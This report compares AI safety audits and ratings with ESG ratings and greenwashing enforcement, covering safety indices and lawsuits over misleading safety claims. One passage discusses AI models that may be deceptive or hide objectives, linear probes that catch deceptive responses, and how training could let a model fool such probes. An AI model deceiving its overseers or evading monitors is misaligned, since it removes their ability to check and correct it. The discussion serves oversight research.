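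Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for many claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently, but they object to using the tests as proof that something is absent. A safety claim may be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that an independent party can't repeat the check or that the evidence is of the wrong type to support the claim.

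Researchers compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that evaluators usually get. Of the seven they examined most closely, none matched that access in every respect. They rated SB 53 among the worst because they think its claims about catastrophic risk require access to the model's internals, which independent evaluators don't have.

That reading makes SB 53 sound more demanding than it is. The act requires a developer to describe and summarise its risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu themselves separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and they checked only four of the 21 texts against the original legal wording. Their argument is stronger as a warning to readers. Even if a developer complies fully with SB 53 and reports its tests honestly, the public may take the report as proof of something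 the tests could not show.

Their remedy is to look inside the model. One method, a linear probe, checks a model's internal activity for a pattern associated with deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 responses out of 100,000 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive. An auditor could use the probe to decide what to examine, but not as proof that a model was deceptive.

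Developers could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want three types of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on that evidence. They propose voluntary trials instead of a legal requirement, and they concede that some of these methods don't yet work securely on the largest models.

Another approach is to assume that a model might be deceptive and limit what it can do. An auditor can check whether a test environment has a working internet connection without knowing anything about the model's aims. That check would have been useful in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026.

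### A tonne of carbon dioxide and a unit of AI risk

Emissions auditors have a large advantage. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whichever factory emits it, and an auditor can calculate a factory's emissions from its gas bills and compare the result with the company's figure.

AI risk has no agreed unit of measurement. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and that evaluators often don't state the standard for passing a test.

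Before accepting a job under the IAASB's standard, an auditor must find that the company's criteria are suitable, meaning that they produce relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable information. An AI developer's own framework may be clear enough for an auditor to judge whether the company followed it, but it is less likely to be neutral or complete, because the developer wrote it. The first AI audits will therefore be most reliable on questions such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, and least reliable on whether the model is safe.

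Sustainability reports also lack a common unit for topics outside climate, so there is no standard way to add worker injuries to river pollution. Investors still want one score for each company, and rating agencies sell them one.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six leading agencies gave the same companies. The average correlation between two agencies' scores was about 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores move together perfectly. One agency's scores therefore account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. An investor who picks one agency's top-rated companies will often find that another agency rates them poorly.

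To explain the differences, they sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories. Agencies can differ in three ways:

- **Measurement.** Two agencies both rate how a company treats its workers, but one uses staff turnover and the other counts lawsuits.
- **Scope.** One agency counts lobbying and the other ignores it.
- **Weight.** Both count lobbying and working conditions, but one thinks lobbying matters more.

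Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. This suggests that raters disagree mainly about the facts, or at least about which facts to use, and much less about values. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that likes a company overall tends to score it well in each category. A company's good reputation can therefore raise its score in categories where it has done nothing to earn it.

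More disclosure doesn't necessarily make raters agree. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) cites evidence that raters disagree more about companies that disclose more, because they interpret the extra information differently. They also disagree more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies. Publishing results may therefore not settle arguments, since people can agree on how many tonnes a company emitted and still disagree on whether that is good for a company of its size and industry.

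A company's rating can also change even if the company itself hasn't. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites research showing that an agency's updates and new weights can alter scores it has already published. According to *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026), ESG funds are more likely to choose a company after its rating rises for purely mechanical reasons. A company can therefore gain investors without cutting emissions.

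A credit rating is a judgement about whether a borrower will repay, and everyone can eventually see whether it did. ESG ratings have no single outcome to check them against, so bad ones aren't exposed in the same way (Berg, 2025). Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless oppose forcing all rating agencies to use one method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They find that the ratings contain some useful information despite the noise.

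### AI safety indices as ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest AI equivalent of an ESG rating. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathers evidence on 37 indicators. Seven experts grade each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

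The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks some of the same companies differently.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (grade points, maximum 4.3) | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |

Of these four, DeepSeek ranks first on the Transparency Index and last on the Future of Life Institute's index, mainly because the two cover different things. The Transparency Index gives developers credit for describing how they built their models, and Stanford CRFM found that developers who let anyone download their models tend to score higher. The Future of Life Institute assesses what companies do about danger, and DeepSeek has no published safety framework. xAI has one, although the panel thought poorly of it.

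Two indices that seem to cover the same subject can rate a company differently, as OpenAI's results show. The Future of Life Institute gave it a B- for "information sharing", one of the better grades in the institute's index. But in 2025 OpenAI was in the bottom two of the six companies that the Transparency Index has scored in every edition. The institute gives credit for signing voluntary commitments, reporting incidents and publishing rules for how a model should behave, while the Transparency Index focuses more on training data and computing power, which OpenAI keeps secret.

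SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how well developers manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. This put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but a year later the Future of Life Institute rated Meta well below Google DeepMind. The gap was much smaller in the institute's grades for safety frameworks alone, where Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a C-. Google DeepMind's larger overall lead came from other subjects, such as risk assessment and existential safety, though some of the difference between the two raters' results may reflect what the companies did during that year.

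These examples suggest that differences in scope explain more of the disagreement among AI indices than among ESG ratings, where differences in measurement were the larger cause. ESG agencies claim to measure roughly the same thing, while the AI indices have different purposes. Anyone who has read what an index counts should not be surprised by a company's rank on it. But most people will see only the headline, and a developer can quote whichever index ranks it highest.

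All three indices rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and xAI does badly on each. This agreement is more informative than any one score because the indices are based on different evidence. It doesn't show that Anthropic is safe, because its C+ is the judgment of seven people using a scale with no agreed unit.

Some features of the Future of Life Institute's method deserve scepticism. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. They also can't check for the rater effect. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas, which could be because it is better at almost everything or because the panel likes it.

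An index can also miss important risks. The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The attack on Hugging Face happened the next month. The panel wasn't necessarily wrong, because a company can run many tests without running them securely. But a reader who used the ranking to judge which company was least likely to lose control of a model would have been badly misled.

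### Penalties for greenwashing

Unlike auditors and raters, regulators can fine a company for giving a false impression. A well-known greenwashing case concerns DWS, the asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. In September 2023 its American subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $19 million over misleading statements about how it used ESG information in choosing investments. In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS €25 million. DWS had advertised itself as a leader in ESG and called ESG part of its "DNA", which the prosecutors said did not match reality.

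Both authorities compared what DWS said about its procedures with the procedures it followed, so neither had to decide how green its investments were. The case is a useful model for AI because outsiders struggle to measure danger but can establish whether a developer carried out a review. The authorities also had help from inside, because DWS's former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, had made the accusations public in 2021. Few outsiders could have known how DWS's fund managers made decisions.

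The EU has made some claims easier to challenge. Under a 2024 directive that national authorities have applied since 27 September 2026, companies may not call a product "eco-friendly" without proof of excellent environmental performance. They also may not call it "climate neutral" if that claim relies on paying to offset its emissions elsewhere. A company that advertises a future environmental target must have a detailed public plan for reaching it, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising a safety commitment that nobody outside the company monitors.

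A stricter proposal, the Green Claims Directive, has stalled. The Commission proposed it in 2023, and it would have required companies to have an independent body approve their environmental claims before using them. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiators cancelled their final meeting. One objection was that the directive would burden very small businesses, which is similar to the argument for Omnibus I.

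Some companies have responded to the risk of criticism by saying less, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter of the companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey came before both DWS penalties, so those can't have caused the silence. Companies may also have feared campaigners, or American politicians hostile to ESG. South Pole has a commercial interest in companies talking about climate services. The survey is reasonable evidence that companies keep quiet about real targets, but we can't tell from it how much of the silence regulators caused.

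### Action over misleading AI safety claims

Authorities have begun to treat statements about AI safety the same way. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning its product almost never made up something dangerous. The Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

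California's lawsuit over OpenAI's assurances about its testing is far larger and bears more directly on AI safety reports. If the case goes to trial, the state can demand internal records, as investigators did with DWS, and compare them with what the company said. The state could win without anyone establishing how dangerous the models were.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 creates another way to challenge misleading safety claims. Investors who buy shares relying on such a claim can sue, and the SEC can act on their behalf.

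Required disclosures can be hard to enforce even when the law is clear. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of checking whether it is true. The paper covers the training data rules in California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. An outsider can sometimes show that a model learned from a particular book by getting the model to repeat passages from it. But a model can learn from a book without repeating it, so failing to extract passages does little to show that the book wasn't used.

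Showing that a list of training data is complete is even harder, because an investigator has to guess what the company left out. Testing a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from people with inside knowledge, such as data workers and suppliers. Regulators will probably depend on such complaints to check safety reports too, which makes the narrow whistleblower protection in SB 53 a bigger weakness than it first appears.

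The Texas case also shows how enforcement could make AI safety reports worse. Pieces got into trouble because it published a precise number that someone could question. If it had said only that its software was "highly reliable", the Attorney General would have had much less to challenge. SB 53's ban on misleading statements creates the same incentive to be vague, because the act doesn't require developers to publish any particular figure.
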